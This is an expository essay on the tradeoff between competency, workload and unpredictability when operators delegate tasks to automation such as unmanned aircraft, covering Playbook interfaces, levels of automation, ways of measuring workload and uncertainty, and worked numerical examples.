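# The tradeoff between competency, workload and unpredictability in delegating to automation

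## Supervising automation by delegating tasks to it

Steering several unmanned aircraft at once is more work than one operator can do. Letting the aircraft fly themselves avoids that work, but the operator then does not know what they will do. People who manage other people usually choose something in between by delegating a task to a subordinate, along with some authority to decide how to do it. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tried to build automation that takes instructions in the same way.

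Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman (2007) argued in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* that any design for such interaction must trade off competency, workload and unpredictability. A human and a machine can reach a given level of competency, meaning success at the task they share, only through some mix of work by the human and machine behaviour that the human cannot predict. A design can therefore reduce either the workload or the unpredictability only by increasing the other or lowering competency.

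In *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) repeated an estimate that each unmanned aircraft then flying over Afghanistan needed four or five controllers, all of them fully occupied and many of them working a joystick. A programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, aimed to reverse that ratio by letting one person control five or more unmanned combat aircraft in a realistic simulation, possibly while flying an aircraft of their own. Miller and colleagues wrote that continuous joystick control of several vehicles was beyond human attention. They offered no measurement, but the staffing estimate makes their claim hard to doubt.

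### Supervisory control and levels of automation

In supervisory control, a human instructs, monitors and corrects automation that carries out the task. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined it for undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the depths at which they could no longer work safely, and nobody could yet build a robot that could work there alone. A vehicle with a modest computer could run itself for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person at the surface watched, occasionally gave it new instructions and took the controls when necessary.

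T. L. Brooks built a small example while working on a thesis at MIT in the same years. The operator of his mechanical arm could record the steps for taking a nut off a bolt: grip the nut, give it half a turn, pull, and if the pull meets resistance, let go and turn again. The operator could then join this sequence to another that dropped the nut in a box, and store both under a single button. After that, the operator only had to put the arm on a nut, press the button and watch. Three decades later the machines were larger and more numerous, but the human's role had changed little. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo expected soldiers to supervise numerous robotic air and ground vehicles and to take manual control only occasionally.

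Sheridan and Verplank also drew up a scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the human does everything unaided, and at level 10 the computer does everything and ignores the human. In the wording later authors usually give, the computer at level 5 carries out a suggestion if the human approves it, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 it acts and then reports what it did.

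A single number can't describe a whole system well, because a machine may do one part of a job alone and need permission for another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the job into four stages of information processing: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. An unmanned aircraft might search for targets on its own, a high level of automation in acquiring information, but need a human's permission before it fires.

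Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, thought this was still too coarse. He observed that the ten levels describe how much the machine may do without asking but little of what it is doing, and that the four stages only sort its activities roughly. He preferred to name the tasks. Where the four-stage model would rate "information acquisition" as highly automated, Miller would write that the automation decides where to point the sensors and reports its decisions to the operator.

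He describes a level of automation as a combination of abstraction, authority and aggregation. The level of abstraction is how high the instruction sits in the hierarchy of tasks, from a whole mission down to a single waypoint. The level of authority is how far the automation may decide and act without informing the human or asking for approval. The level of aggregation is how many resources it may use. He illustrates this with travel booking. An assistant who can act on "get me to Los Angeles on Monday" has more autonomy than one who needs to be told which website to use and whether to book a car. The assistant also gains autonomy if the boss stops checking each booking or raises the spending limit.

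### Adaptable and adaptive automation

In most automated systems, the designer divides the work between human and machine once, before anyone uses the system. *What to Automate* (2013) traces many of automation's known limitations to this practice. Bainbridge (1983) had already warned in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may add to the problems with the human operator instead of removing them. The machine usually does the routine work while the operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions, so the operator has had little practice when an emergency comes and may not have followed what led up to it.

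One response is to let the division of labour between human and machine change while the system is running. In adaptable automation the human changes it, as when a pilot switches an autopilot on for the cruise and off for the landing. In adaptive automation the machine changes its own level of automation in response to events, how well the work is going or signs of the operator's state. Researchers working on military cockpits in the early 1990s pursued adaptive automation, hoping that a system would keep the pilot's workload near the best level by turning its own functions on and off.

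Adaptive automation reassigns tasks itself, which saves a busy pilot from having to do so but means that the machine's role can change without the pilot asking. With adaptable automation, the pilot controls these changes, but deciding on them adds to the pilot's workload.

Authors do not always use these terms strictly. In 2005, Miller called his own system, Playbook, a type of adaptive automation, but its operators raise and lower the level of automation themselves, which makes it adaptable in the sense used here.

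### Plays

Playbook is a family of delegation interfaces that Miller and his colleagues modelled on team sports. A quarterback cannot direct ten teammates' every step while also playing, so the team learns a book of plays in advance. A play is a named task template that sets a goal and a range of acceptable methods and leaves the remaining choices to whoever carries it out.

Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, uses the "Hail Mary" pass in American football as an example. Many players run as far down the field as they can, and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them to gain a lot of ground. Two words or a gesture are enough to call it. The call leaves open how many players run, which paths they take, how they dodge, who gets the ball and when, so in principle there are infinitely many ways to play a Hail Mary. It still excludes many other ways to gain ground. A player who tucks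 the ball under his arm and runs may get just as far, but he has not carried out the play that was called. Everyone who hears the call therefore knows roughly what behaviour to expect, but not the details.

A captain with more time can add to the call, for instance by telling four players which routes to run. This takes effort. Miller says that reviewing the plan with the team takes even longer but gives the captain a better idea of what the players will do. He offers this as an observation about delegation and reports no experiment on it.

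Miller points out that no captain has to tell football players not to shoot the opposing team, because they share rules and priorities that reach far beyond the playbook. Machines lack this common sense, which also helps players when a play breaks down. A quarterback who cannot pass may run with the ball because he knows that the team wants to gain ground. Some machines have built-in safe behaviours as a limited substitute. An unmanned aircraft may fly back to a set point when it loses its control signal, and may raise an alert when its fuel runs low. If an operator poorly understands the behaviours that designers have built in, a short instruction can lead to results that surprise the operator, even though the aircraft has followed it exactly.

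### The task model that human and machine share

A machine can act on the name of a play only if someone has defined what the name covers. Playbook does this with a hierarchical task model, a tree that breaks each task into smaller ones. Miller and colleagues gave a simplified tree for unmanned combat aircraft that records the necessary parts of each task, their order and the permitted alternatives. At the top is "Perform mission", which divides into three kinds of mission, including a ground attack. A ground attack must contain a flight in, an attack on the target and a flight out. It may also include suppressing enemy defences by artillery support, a decoy or an auxiliary attack. The flight in must begin with a take-off, may include a step in which the aircraft assemble, and then continues to the objective.

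The operator and the planning software both work from this tree. When the operator selects a ground attack, the software already has a list of its parts and a record of which details the operator must supply (the target) and which the software may choose (the route). The operator can give an instruction at any level of the tree, and the automation handles everything below that instruction, within any limits the operator adds.

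No operator could usefully fill in the whole tree. Miller and colleagues imagine a mission plan so complete that it specifies a flap setting of 3.17 degrees at 13:42:27.16. The pilot or the control software can determine the right setting only a fraction of a second before the aircraft needs it, so such a plan would be out of date before take-off. In practice, the only fully detailed missions are records of missions already flown. Operators therefore always leave some details open when they give instructions, and they choose how much to specify.

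The prototype that Miller's group built with Honeywell Laboratories shows how this works at a screen. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, describes a session in which the operator is planning a mission on the ground, before the aircraft leave:

1. The operator picks one of three top-level plays, here "Airfield Denial", an attack that puts an enemy airfield out of use.
2. The operator marks four places on a map: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The software cannot go on without them.
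3. The operator may now press "Finish Plan", or may first go further down the tree and choose, say, the particular aircraft, the waypoints, or whether the aircraft fly in formation or dispersed.
4. The planning software fills in everything that the operator left open. If no workable plan fits the instructions, for example because the target lies beyond the aircraft's fuel range, it reports that instead.
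5. During the flight a separate program makes small adjustments to the plan and passes commands to the ordinary control software.

Operators could produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five on-screen selections. That count does not show how long they took to choose, whether they checked the finished plan, or whether the flight matched what they had in mind. Operators of the prototype could not yet add a new top-level play, so they depended on the designers having foreseen the kind of mission they wanted. Commands to aircraft already in the air were still under development.

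### What the 2007 paper set out to do

By 2007 most of these parts existed, and Miller and Parasuraman combined them into a general argument for delegation. They wanted an operator to be able to direct automation as flexibly as a supervisor directs capable staff, giving as much or as little instruction as the moment requires. Their paper reviews the problems of fixed and adaptive automation and compares both with delegation between people. It redefines a level of automation as a pattern of roles and permissions for each task, and argues that delegation requires a task model shared by the human and the machine. It then describes an architecture modeled on a sports playbook and a prototype for planning unmanned aircraft missions, with a worked scenario of its use.

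On this view, fixed automation ties the operator to a division of labour that the designer chose without knowing the circumstances of the day. Delegation lets the operator change that division for each task. Its advantage over adaptive automation is that the machine takes on a larger role only when the operator gives it one. Miller and Parasuraman expected delegation to improve situation awareness, balance workload better and raise overall performance. Miller and colleagues had claimed similar benefits in 2002, attributing them to the operator's continued involvement in making, reviewing and monitoring the plan. Delegation therefore reduces workload only if this involvement takes less effort than the steering it replaces.

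The 2007 paper offers an argument and a prototype. Its scenario demonstrates that software can accept instructions at several levels of detail and turn them into a plan, but the paper reports no experiment on whether this reduced operators' workload or helped them predict what the aircraft would do. Miller and Parasuraman likewise derived the tradeoff by reasoning about what delegation involves, rather than by measuring competency, workload or unpredictability.

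## What competency, workload and unpredictability mean

Testing that reasoning requires knowing how much competency, workload and unpredictability a given arrangement has. Miller and Parasuraman were writing about a human who supervises a machine, and all three quantities depend on both the human and the machine. The everyday meanings of the words are misleading here, because competency sounds like a quality of the machine alone and unpredictability sounds like randomness.

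### Competency

Competency is how well the human and the automation together achieve the goal in the expected conditions. To measure it, a researcher has to specify the goal, the conditions and a score. If an operator sends unmanned aircraft to photograph targets, the score might be the share of targets photographed within an hour, and the conditions might be ordinary weather, a trained operator and every aircraft working. Competency may change with a different operator or worse weather, even though the software is the same.

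Competency, measured only under expected conditions, doesn't show how well a design performs when something fails. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves joint performance while all goes well but also makes people more dependent on the automation, so performance may be worse when it fails. Two designs can therefore have the same competency but perform very differently when a sensor breaks. A researcher who cares about performance during such failures needs to score it separately.

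A machine's reliability is how often it does its own part correctly. Competency can be lower, since an aircraft may fly flawlessly to a target that the operator marked in the wrong place. It can also be higher, because a good operator catches the machine's mistakes. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues treated reliability and competency separately. Their participants watched for failures of an automated system while managing resources and doing a tracking task that switched between automatic and manual control. The researchers set the monitored system's reliability to high or low, then measured situation awareness, subjective workload and performance on each task.

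When a human corrects a machine's mistakes, a record of the finished results can hide how weak the machine is. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking and gives a simple formula for it. Raw success is the share of outputs that the machine gets right unaided, and the catch rate is the share of its errors that a reviewer finds and repairs. Then:

corrected success = raw success + (1 − raw success) × catch rate

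In Azevedo's worked example, raw success is 0.667 and the catch rate is 0.70, so corrected success is 0.667 + 0.333 × 0.70 = 0.90. Dividing 0.90 by 0.667 gives a "masking index" of 1.35, which means that anyone who judges the machine by the finished results will overestimate its competency by 35%.

The size of that gap depends partly on how the model treats old evidence. The machine in the example has a true skill of 0.80, but Azevedo arrives at 0.667 because his model gives evidence less weight as it ages and gives no credit to a machine without recent evidence. If raw success were 0.80, the same reviewer would raise it to 0.94, and the index would be about 1.18. Roughly half of the 35% therefore comes from this discounting, and the rest from the reviewer's corrections.

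Azevedo tested masking in simulations, where a rule that relied on corrected success gave the machine 36% too much authority. The simulations make the same assumptions as the formulas: every output is either right or wrong, the catch rate never changes, and the machine does not adapt to its reviewer. Azevedo says this is not a study of systems in use, and the reviewer in his model may be another program instead of a person. The simulations therefore can't show how large masking is among human operators. The basic arithmetic is safer because it assumes only that the reviewer repairs some errors and adds none.

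His remedy is to record outcomes before and after correction. Playbook's software could save the planner's original version of each plan, and researchers could run it in a simulator alongside the version the operator approved. The difference between the two scores would be the operator's contribution.

That contribution can take a great deal of work. Azevedo considers a machine that gets 55% of its outputs right and a reviewer who catches 65% of the errors in whatever they review. For 80% of the finished outputs to be right, the reviewer has to check about 85% of everything the machine produces. The resulting competency score of 80% would not show how much the human had to review.

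### Workload

Workload is the mainly mental demand on the human of doing a task and of instructing, monitoring, checking and correcting the automation. Delegation mostly removes the demand of doing the task. *Human Supervisory Control of Automation* (Sheridan, 2021) divides the supervisor's role into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning, none of which is the task itself. For delegation in plays, it is convenient to split the supervisor's work into instructing, monitoring, checking and recovering.

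Instructing automation includes deciding what to ask for as well as entering the request. The National Academies note that automation people must program involves significant workload, because someone has to set it up for different conditions at various times. A play can make the request quicker to enter, but the operator still has to work out which play fits the situation.

Monitoring means following what the automation does while it works. How much work this takes depends on what the operator has arranged to be told. Miller gives the example of an anaesthesiologist who supervises several subordinates. She reviews their plans at the start and gets periodic updates, and they interrupt her only if something departs significantly from the plan. An operator whose aircraft send no such alerts has to keep checking whether they are still following the plan.

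Checking means comparing a plan or a result with what the operator wanted. How much of it there is depends largely on the level of authority, which Miller sorts into several categories:

- With "approval" authority, the automation may not act until the supervisor has approved a plan, so the supervisor has to read every plan.
- With "override" authority, it goes ahead unless the supervisor steps in, so the supervisor has to spot a bad plan in time. Miller warns that the human may be unable to step in fast enough, or may destabilise the system by doing so.
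- With "inform" authority, it reports its decisions, but the supervisor can no longer change them.
- With "full" authority, it need not report at all.

Recovering means putting things right after a failure. This work may be rare, but it comes all at once, and the operator must first find out what happened. Bainbridge's warning about operators who are out of practice applies here. Parasuraman and Miller (2006) accept that automation can sometimes increase workload and the need for training, so a design that saves work on most days may still need more highly trained people.

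#### Asking operators to rate it

The best-known way to measure workload is to ask the person who did the task. Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published the NASA Task Load Index, usually called NASA-TLX, in 1988. After a task, the person rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (how hurried the pace felt), performance, effort and frustration. A high rating for performance means the person thinks they did badly. For each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the person then picks the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15.

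An invented set of answers from an operator of several aircraft shows how this works:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Total | | 15 | 990 |

The weighted score is 990 ÷ 15 = 66. Many researchers leave out the pairs and average the six ratings, which here gives 50, so comparing two experiments requires knowing which version each one used.

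NASA-TLX measures what kind of demand people felt, but not which part of the job caused it. If a new interface halves the work of instructing but doubles the work of monitoring, the score may not change. A single rating at the end of a half-hour mission also relies on imperfect memory and can fail to reflect two frantic minutes of recovery. One person's 60 may be another's 80, so it helps to compare the same people under different conditions.

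Some of the ratings in the workload questionnaire overlap with competency and unpredictability. On the performance scale, operators rate how well they think the task went, which is close to competency. They may also report frustration because an aircraft did something unexpected. If the overall score rises with unpredictability, part of that relation may therefore come from the questionnaire itself. Researchers can guard against this by reporting the six ratings separately.

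Performance can't stand in for workload either, since people may do well only because they are working harder.

#### Secondary tasks and response times

Another method is to give the operator a second task, such as pressing a key whenever a light comes on, and see how well they do it. If supervising the aircraft takes up most of their attention, they will miss more lights. This measures spare capacity during the mission and doesn't rely on the operator's memory. But the second task adds to the workload, and it may compete with only part of the job. Listening for a tone, for instance, interferes less with watching a map than reading a message does.

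It can also mislead, especially with automation, because automation both allows and encourages people to turn their attention to other things, as the National Academies point out. An operator who responds to every light may have capacity to spare, or may have stopped watching the aircraft. To tell which, researchers have to measure how well the operator is supervising at the same time.

Response times are easy to collect because the software can log when an alert appeared and when the operator acted. A slow response may mean that the operator was busy, looking elsewhere, or thinking carefully about a hard choice. A quick response can be a bad sign if the operator approved a plan without reading it. Response times are most useful when researchers also know whether the response was right.

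Logs can also help split the total by recording how long the operator spent entering instructions and how long reading plans. They are least useful for measuring monitoring, since a person can look at a map without following what it shows. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) reported that mental workload in supervisory control had proved extremely difficult to measure or estimate. Researchers have used more instruments since then, but none of those described here measures all four parts of a supervisor's work, so anyone who claims that delegation "reduces workload" needs to name the instrument used.

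### Unpredictability

Unpredictability is the human supervisor's uncertainty about what the automation will do. Suppose a supervisor thinks that an aircraft may take any of four routes and has no reason to favour one, so she gives each a probability of 1/4. Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility, is then two bits. If a colleague tells her that the aircraft never flies over the town, which rules out two of the routes, her uncertainty falls to one bit, although nothing about the aircraft has changed.

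Azevedo uses the same formula for a different quantity, "process entropy", which measures how widely a workflow's choices of route, tool and timing vary. A workflow that always takes the same route has zero routing entropy, but a supervisor who doesn't know the route may still be very uncertain about it. A workflow can also be random in ways that don't affect what the supervisor needs to predict. A camera that scans a field in random order may still cover the whole field every minute, and the supervisor may need to know only that.

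Error is also separate from unpredictability, because an accurate system may be hard to predict and an inaccurate one easy. *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008) treated predictability and accuracy as separate factors in a study of interfaces that rearrange themselves for the user. Increasing either one made users more satisfied, but accuracy had the stronger effect on performance, which surprised the researchers. People may therefore put up with some unpredictability if the machine is usually right, although the study's task, choosing a button on a screen, is much less risky than supervising an aircraft.

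A machine is opaque when people can't see how it reaches its decisions. Opacity often makes behaviour hard to predict, but experience can make up for it. Most drivers know what their car will do when they brake, though few could explain the anti-lock system. Making a machine more transparent doesn't always help. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that automation can't save people any mental work if they have to be aware of everything it is doing and why. The National Academies add that transparency helps only once the person's attention is on the system.

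Distrust is doubt that an agent will serve the supervisor's goals. Miller uses Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals in an uncertain situation. A person can trust a pilot to choose a good route without knowing which route it will be. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't measure unpredictability, though it may help explain why one supervisor checks more than another.

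#### Measuring a supervisor's uncertainty

The most direct method is to pause a simulation, ask the operator what the automation will do next, then resume and compare the answer with what happens. Asking for probabilities is better than asking for a single guess, because operators can be certain and wrong. An operator who gives the northern route a 90% chance feels little uncertainty, but if the aircraft goes south, she has predicted badly. An experiment should report both her stated confidence, which measures how uncertain she feels, and her accuracy over many such questions, which measures how well founded that feeling is.

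This method has its own problems. The question may prompt the operator to think about something she would otherwise have ignored, and stopping the mission changes the task. Researchers also have to decide how detailed a prediction to ask for, because almost any operator can predict that an aircraft will fly towards its target, but hardly any could predict its exact path.

Counting surprises is less disruptive. The operator can press a button when the automation does something unexpected, or the researcher can count how often the operator asks what it is doing. But the operator has to notice an event to be surprised by it, and according to the National Academies, people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and away from the centre of their gaze. An inattentive operator may therefore report few surprises while the automation keeps doing things she would not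 have expected. The count may also include surprises caused by the weather or the enemy.

Situation-awareness probes are questions, usually asked during a pause, about what is happening, what it means and what will happen soon. Only questions about what the automation will do measure unpredictability directly. An operator may know the position and fuel of every aircraft but not know which one will turn back first. An overall situation-awareness score is only a proxy for unpredictability, as are surprise counts and the number of times an operator intervenes.

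All these methods try to identify the operator's picture of how the machine works. The National Research Council wrote in 1983 that researchers lacked well-developed ways to do this, and cited the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as an example of the disasters that a wrong picture can lead to. Asking for predictions avoids part of the difficulty, because the researcher can score the answers without knowing how the operator reached them.

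### Four test cases

#### A deterministic planner that its user does not understand

Planning software can be highly unpredictable to its operator even if its plans are excellent and it always produces the same plan from the same inputs. For example, the software might weigh fuel against the risk of enemy fire without the operator knowing how. The wind, the fuel and the enemy's positions change from day to day, so the plans change too, and she can't see why.

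She can reduce her uncertainty by reading the finished plan before the aircraft take off, but checking it takes work. Her uncertainty before pressing "Finish Plan" is therefore a different quantity from her uncertainty after reading the result. Researchers who ask users for predictions have to report whether they asked before or after the users read the plan. Otherwise, one interface may seem more predictable than another only because its users had already read the plan.

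#### A device that always does the same wrong thing

Suppose a camera always points five degrees to the left of where its operator tells it to. The first photograph surprises her, but by the tenth she is aiming five degrees to the right and getting the picture she wants. The camera's error hasn't changed, but she can now predict it almost perfectly. She still has little reason to trust the camera to follow a plain instruction. Their joint competency may be high, but she has to make a small correction each time.

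The remedy for masking would not reveal the fault in this case. Azevedo's reviewer corrects the machine's outputs, so a record made before the correction shows the errors. The camera operator corrects for the fault in her instructions, so every photograph comes out right the first time, and records from before and after a review would both show no errors. The fault would show up only if someone compared her instructions with where the camera pointed, or if a newcomer took the controls.

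#### A colleague whose methods vary but whose results do not

A traveller asks an experienced assistant to get him to Los Angeles by Monday. The assistant books a different airline each time, sometimes with a change of planes or through another airport, but the traveller always arrives by Monday. He can confidently predict the result but can hardly predict the method. The method of a "Hail Mary" pass is similarly unpredictable, but its result is uncertain too.

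Whether the assistant counts as unpredictable depends on the level of the task being considered. A traveller who only wants to arrive doesn't need to know the airlines in advance, but a friend who plans to meet him at a stopover needs to know the route. Similarly, the operator of an unmanned aircraft may be content not to know its path until another aircraft has to cross it. A measure of unpredictability should therefore cover the behaviour that the supervisor needs to anticipate. Counting every variation in method would rate the assistant as a poor choice, even though most travellers would be glad to have him.

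#### One system with a novice and an expert

Miller remarks that a team of trained pilots who hear only that the day's task is "Airfield Denial" would have a very good general picture of the mission. They know the steps involved and their order. A novice who selects the same play on the same screen may know only that it has something to do with an airfield. The unpredictability is much greater for the novice, even though the software and the instruction are the same.

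Workload and competency can change as well. Miller holds that a supervisor who doubts a subordinate's abilities should give more explicit instructions and more oversight. A novice who doesn't know what the planner can do has good reason to follow this advice, which means more work instructing and checking. If she doesn't do that work, she may accept a plan that an expert would have rejected, lowering the competency of the pair. But an expert who knows an older version of the software may confidently expect the new version to do things it no longer does.

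A single figure for a system's unpredictability can't cover both users. An experiment with students who have had an hour's practice measures how unpredictable the system is to students with that much practice. Researchers who want to know how unpredictable it is to trained operators have to test trained operators, or at least follow the students long enough to see how quickly their predictions improve.

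## Why the three are said to trade off

A supervisor who delegates more of a job usually has less work to do but knows less about what will happen. Miller and Parasuraman drew this tradeoff between workload and unpredictability, at a given level of competency, as an adjustable triangle.

### The adjustable triangle

Miller restated the tradeoff in 2016, describing supervisory control as a recurring design problem with a family of recurring solutions. In his account, the problem is that people want to reach a goal in a particular way without doing all the work or having all the skills it requires. A designer has to pick one of the many arrangements between keeping every function and handing them all over.

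Miller added that better design can sometimes reduce both workload and unpredictability, which he compared to shortening the height of the triangle. The comparison makes sense if competency is the base and the other two are the sides. Sliding the top corner sideways shortens one side and lengthens the other, while lowering it shortens both. If the base is 10 units long and the top corner is 4 units above the base's midpoint, each side is about 6.4 units long. Sliding the corner 3 units towards the workload end of the base makes the workload side about 4.5 and the unpredictability side about 8.9. Lowering it instead to 2 units above the midpoint makes both sides about 5.4.

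The triangle is only a guide to the direction in which each quantity moves, because minutes of work can't be added to a degree of uncertainty. Taken literally, it would mean that even a perfect design needs some minimum of workload and unpredictability combined, and that a more ambitious goal raises that minimum, since any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third.

A single system may need a different balance of workload and unpredictability for each task. When the crew of an attack and scout helicopter met an enemy, a computer aid called the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate worked out nearby places where the helicopter would be hidden and safe from fire. A delay could kill the crew, so the two pilots authorised this task before the mission and could not interrupt it, although the system only recommended places and did not fly the helicopter to them. The system also drafted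 a report of the contact for headquarters. This was less urgent, so a pilot usually reviewed and edited the draft, but the pilots could authorise the system in advance to send reports unreviewed under certain conditions, such as when they were very busy. The pilots accepted some unpredictability to find cover faster, and usually accepted some work to know what a report contained.

### The steps of the argument

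The reasoning behind the triangle has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To reach a given competency, someone has to make certain decisions, such as which route each aircraft flies.
2. Every decision that the human keeps costs her work.
3. The human is less certain about decisions that the automation makes than about those she makes herself.
4. Therefore, while the design stays the same, she can reduce her work only by becoming less certain, and can become more certain only by working more.

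Miller's argument against full transparency implies that showing the operator everything the automation decides would not avoid the tradeoff, because information about a delegated decision reduces uncertainty only when someone takes the time to absorb it.

The conclusion also needs two assumptions that are not among the premises. The first is that a delegated decision takes the human less work than one she makes herself. This doesn't follow from the fact that her own decisions take work, because delegated ones may take more. The second is that the machine decides well enough to keep competency at the same level. Both assumptions are often true, but they depend on the task and the machine, and much of the disagreement about the triangle is about them.

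### A worked example

An invented mission with ten decisions shows how the argument works in numbers. The operator takes 30 seconds to specify a decision herself, or 5 seconds to monitor it if she delegates it. The machine picks one of two options that seem equally likely to her, so each delegated decision carries one bit of uncertainty. It decides as well as she does, so competency stays the same. If she delegates *k* decisions, then:

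workload = 30 × (10 − *k*) + 5 × *k* = 300 − 25*k* seconds

unpredictability = *k* bits

If she delegates nothing, she spends 300 seconds and has no uncertainty about the machine's choices. If she delegates five decisions, she spends 175 seconds and has 5 bits of uncertainty, and if she delegates all ten, she spends 50 seconds and has 10 bits. Each bit of uncertainty she accepts saves her 25 seconds.

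The table shows the effect of changing one assumption while holding the others fixed. Competency, the expected number of correct decisions out of ten, is the same in every row except the last.

| Assumption | Delegate none | Delegate five | Delegate ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 300 s, 0 bits | 175 s, 5 bits | 50 s, 10 bits |
| Monitoring takes 40 seconds | 300 s, 0 bits | 350 s, 5 bits | 400 s, 10 bits |
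| Practice halves the uncertainty | 300 s, 0 bits | 175 s, 2.5 bits | 50 s, 5 bits |
| Human is right 80% of the time, machine 90% | 300 s, 0 bits, 8 correct | 175 s, 5 bits, 8.5 correct | 50 s, 10 bits, 9 correct |

When monitoring takes 40 seconds, the tradeoff disappears, because delegation leads to both more work and more unpredictability than if the operator made every decision herself. Delegation reduces her workload only if monitoring takes less than 30 seconds, the time she takes to specify a decision.

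With practice the tradeoff remains, but on better terms. Each bit of uncertainty now saves 50 seconds instead of 25.

If the machine decides better than the human, delegation reduces workload and raises competency, and only unpredictability gets worse. Some combinations of the three also become impossible. An operator who needs nine correct decisions out of ten can't get them by deciding herself, even if she spends 30 seconds on each. Miller allows for this when he says that the range of possible arrangements may be limited.

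The example also simplifies by adding up the bits, which is correct only if the ten choices are independent. If all ten follow from whether the aircraft pass north or south of a town, delegating them leaves the operator with only one bit of uncertainty. A familiar play may work this way, because its parts belong together. Counting the decisions that a play leaves open can therefore greatly overstate how unpredictable it is.

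Switching between tasks takes time that the example leaves out. *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, 2007) lists long switching times and increased or unbalanced workload as possible problems with delegation interfaces. In its planned scenario, one operator supervises two ground robots and a helicopter that search for roadside bombs. The operator has to monitor the robots' movement, bomb clearing and firing, and take over if the robots perform badly enough to threaten the mission. If turning to each delegated decision took 10 seconds in the invented mission, delegating all ten would take 150 seconds instead of 50.

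The arithmetic compares the time saved with the uncertainty added, but it doesn't determine whether the operator should accept the trade. An operator might accept one bit of uncertainty about a camera angle to save 25 seconds, but not one bit about where an armed aircraft will fire. Freedy and colleagues, who included Parasuraman, wrote that if automation adapts without the user's approval or knowledge, the harm from unpredictability may outweigh the benefit of the automation. They were describing a design and planned experiments, and did not measure that harm.

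### When checking costs more than doing

Many tasks are easier to do than to check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper on AI agents, or programs that carry out tasks with some independence, defines a task's verifiability as how difficult and costly it is to validate the outcome. Verifiability is high for a mathematical proof, which software can check, and low for open-ended research. Whoever delegates such research therefore needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive, labour-intensive oversight. To be sure that a research summary has missed nothing important, a reader may have to repeat much of the search.

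Tomašev and colleagues argue that in critical work, rigorous monitoring may cost so much that delegating to a person is cheaper than delegating to an AI. They also distinguish reversible tasks, such as drafting an email, from irreversible ones, such as sending it. The sender can correct a draft whenever they have time to read it, but checking the email after it has been sent is too late. The paper proposes a framework and doesn't measure checking time, so it gives a reason to expect the tradeoff to fail in some tasks but doesn't show how common those tasks are.

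The tradeoff can remain even when checking is slow, because an operator may choose not to check. Suppose that in the invented mission she can spend 40 seconds reading each of the machine's choices before it acts, or skip the reading and do no monitoring either. Delegating all ten decisions and reading none takes none of her time and leaves 10 bits of uncertainty. Reading three takes 120 seconds and leaves 7 bits, although she could get the same certainty in 90 seconds by making those three decisions herself. Either way, she exchanges more work for more certainty.

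The tradeoff disappears when she has to check everything. Delegating and reading all ten decisions takes 400 seconds, while making them herself takes 300, and neither leaves any uncertainty, so she gains nothing by delegating. This is most likely when the task is both hard to check and too important to leave unchecked, which is also when Tomašev and colleagues expect AI delegation to become expensive.

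Checking time also limits how much one person can supervise. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "span of control" from the study of organisations, meaning the number of workers a manager can manage effectively. They consider it crucial to find out how many AI agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. An operator with 300 seconds could monitor 60 delegated decisions at 5 seconds each, but only seven at 40 seconds each. A small increase in the work of checking each decision may therefore matter much more to someone with a hundred decisions than to someone with ten.

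Some experimental evidence shows that giving a machine more to do can increase a person's workload. In *What to Automate*, adaptive automation reduced workload for participants who received auditory alerts and increased it for those whose driving was partly automated. The alerts group also performed better and worried less, though they reported more time pressure and effort than the driving group. *What to Automate* concludes that designers should choose the type of automation based on which mental resources the task burdens. Participants did not delegate in plays, and the result does not separate the work of checking the automation from other possible causes of the added workload.

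Instructing the machine can also take a lot of work. Følstad, Engen and colleagues (2017), in *Automation in Human-Machine Networks*, interviewed six developers' representatives and six users of a public crisis management system. Users had great freedom to configure the system, but they said that many crisis professionals knew their own work well and lacked the technical knowledge to set it up for their organisation. They wanted the system to find the relevant action plans and checklists by itself. Keeping more decisions meant more work for these users, as the triangle implies, but they also had to work to instruct the system before they could delegate anything to it.

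### What experience changes

Practice can make automation more predictable without changing its design. After some practice in the invented mission, an operator may correctly give one option a probability of about 89%, which leaves half a bit of uncertainty instead of one bit. If she eventually learns to predict every choice, she can delegate all ten decisions with 50 seconds of work and no uncertainty, which gives her the lowest workload and the lowest unpredictability together.

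This is a problem for the triangle if only better design can lower its height. A defender can reply that the tradeoff applies to one operator at one stage of her training, when delegating another decision still leaves her with whatever uncertainty she has not yet learned to remove. This reply holds for a moderately experienced operator, but not for one who can already predict the machine completely. The tradeoff should therefore be weakest in routine work with long-serving staff, and strongest where new conditions keep producing behaviour they have not seen before.

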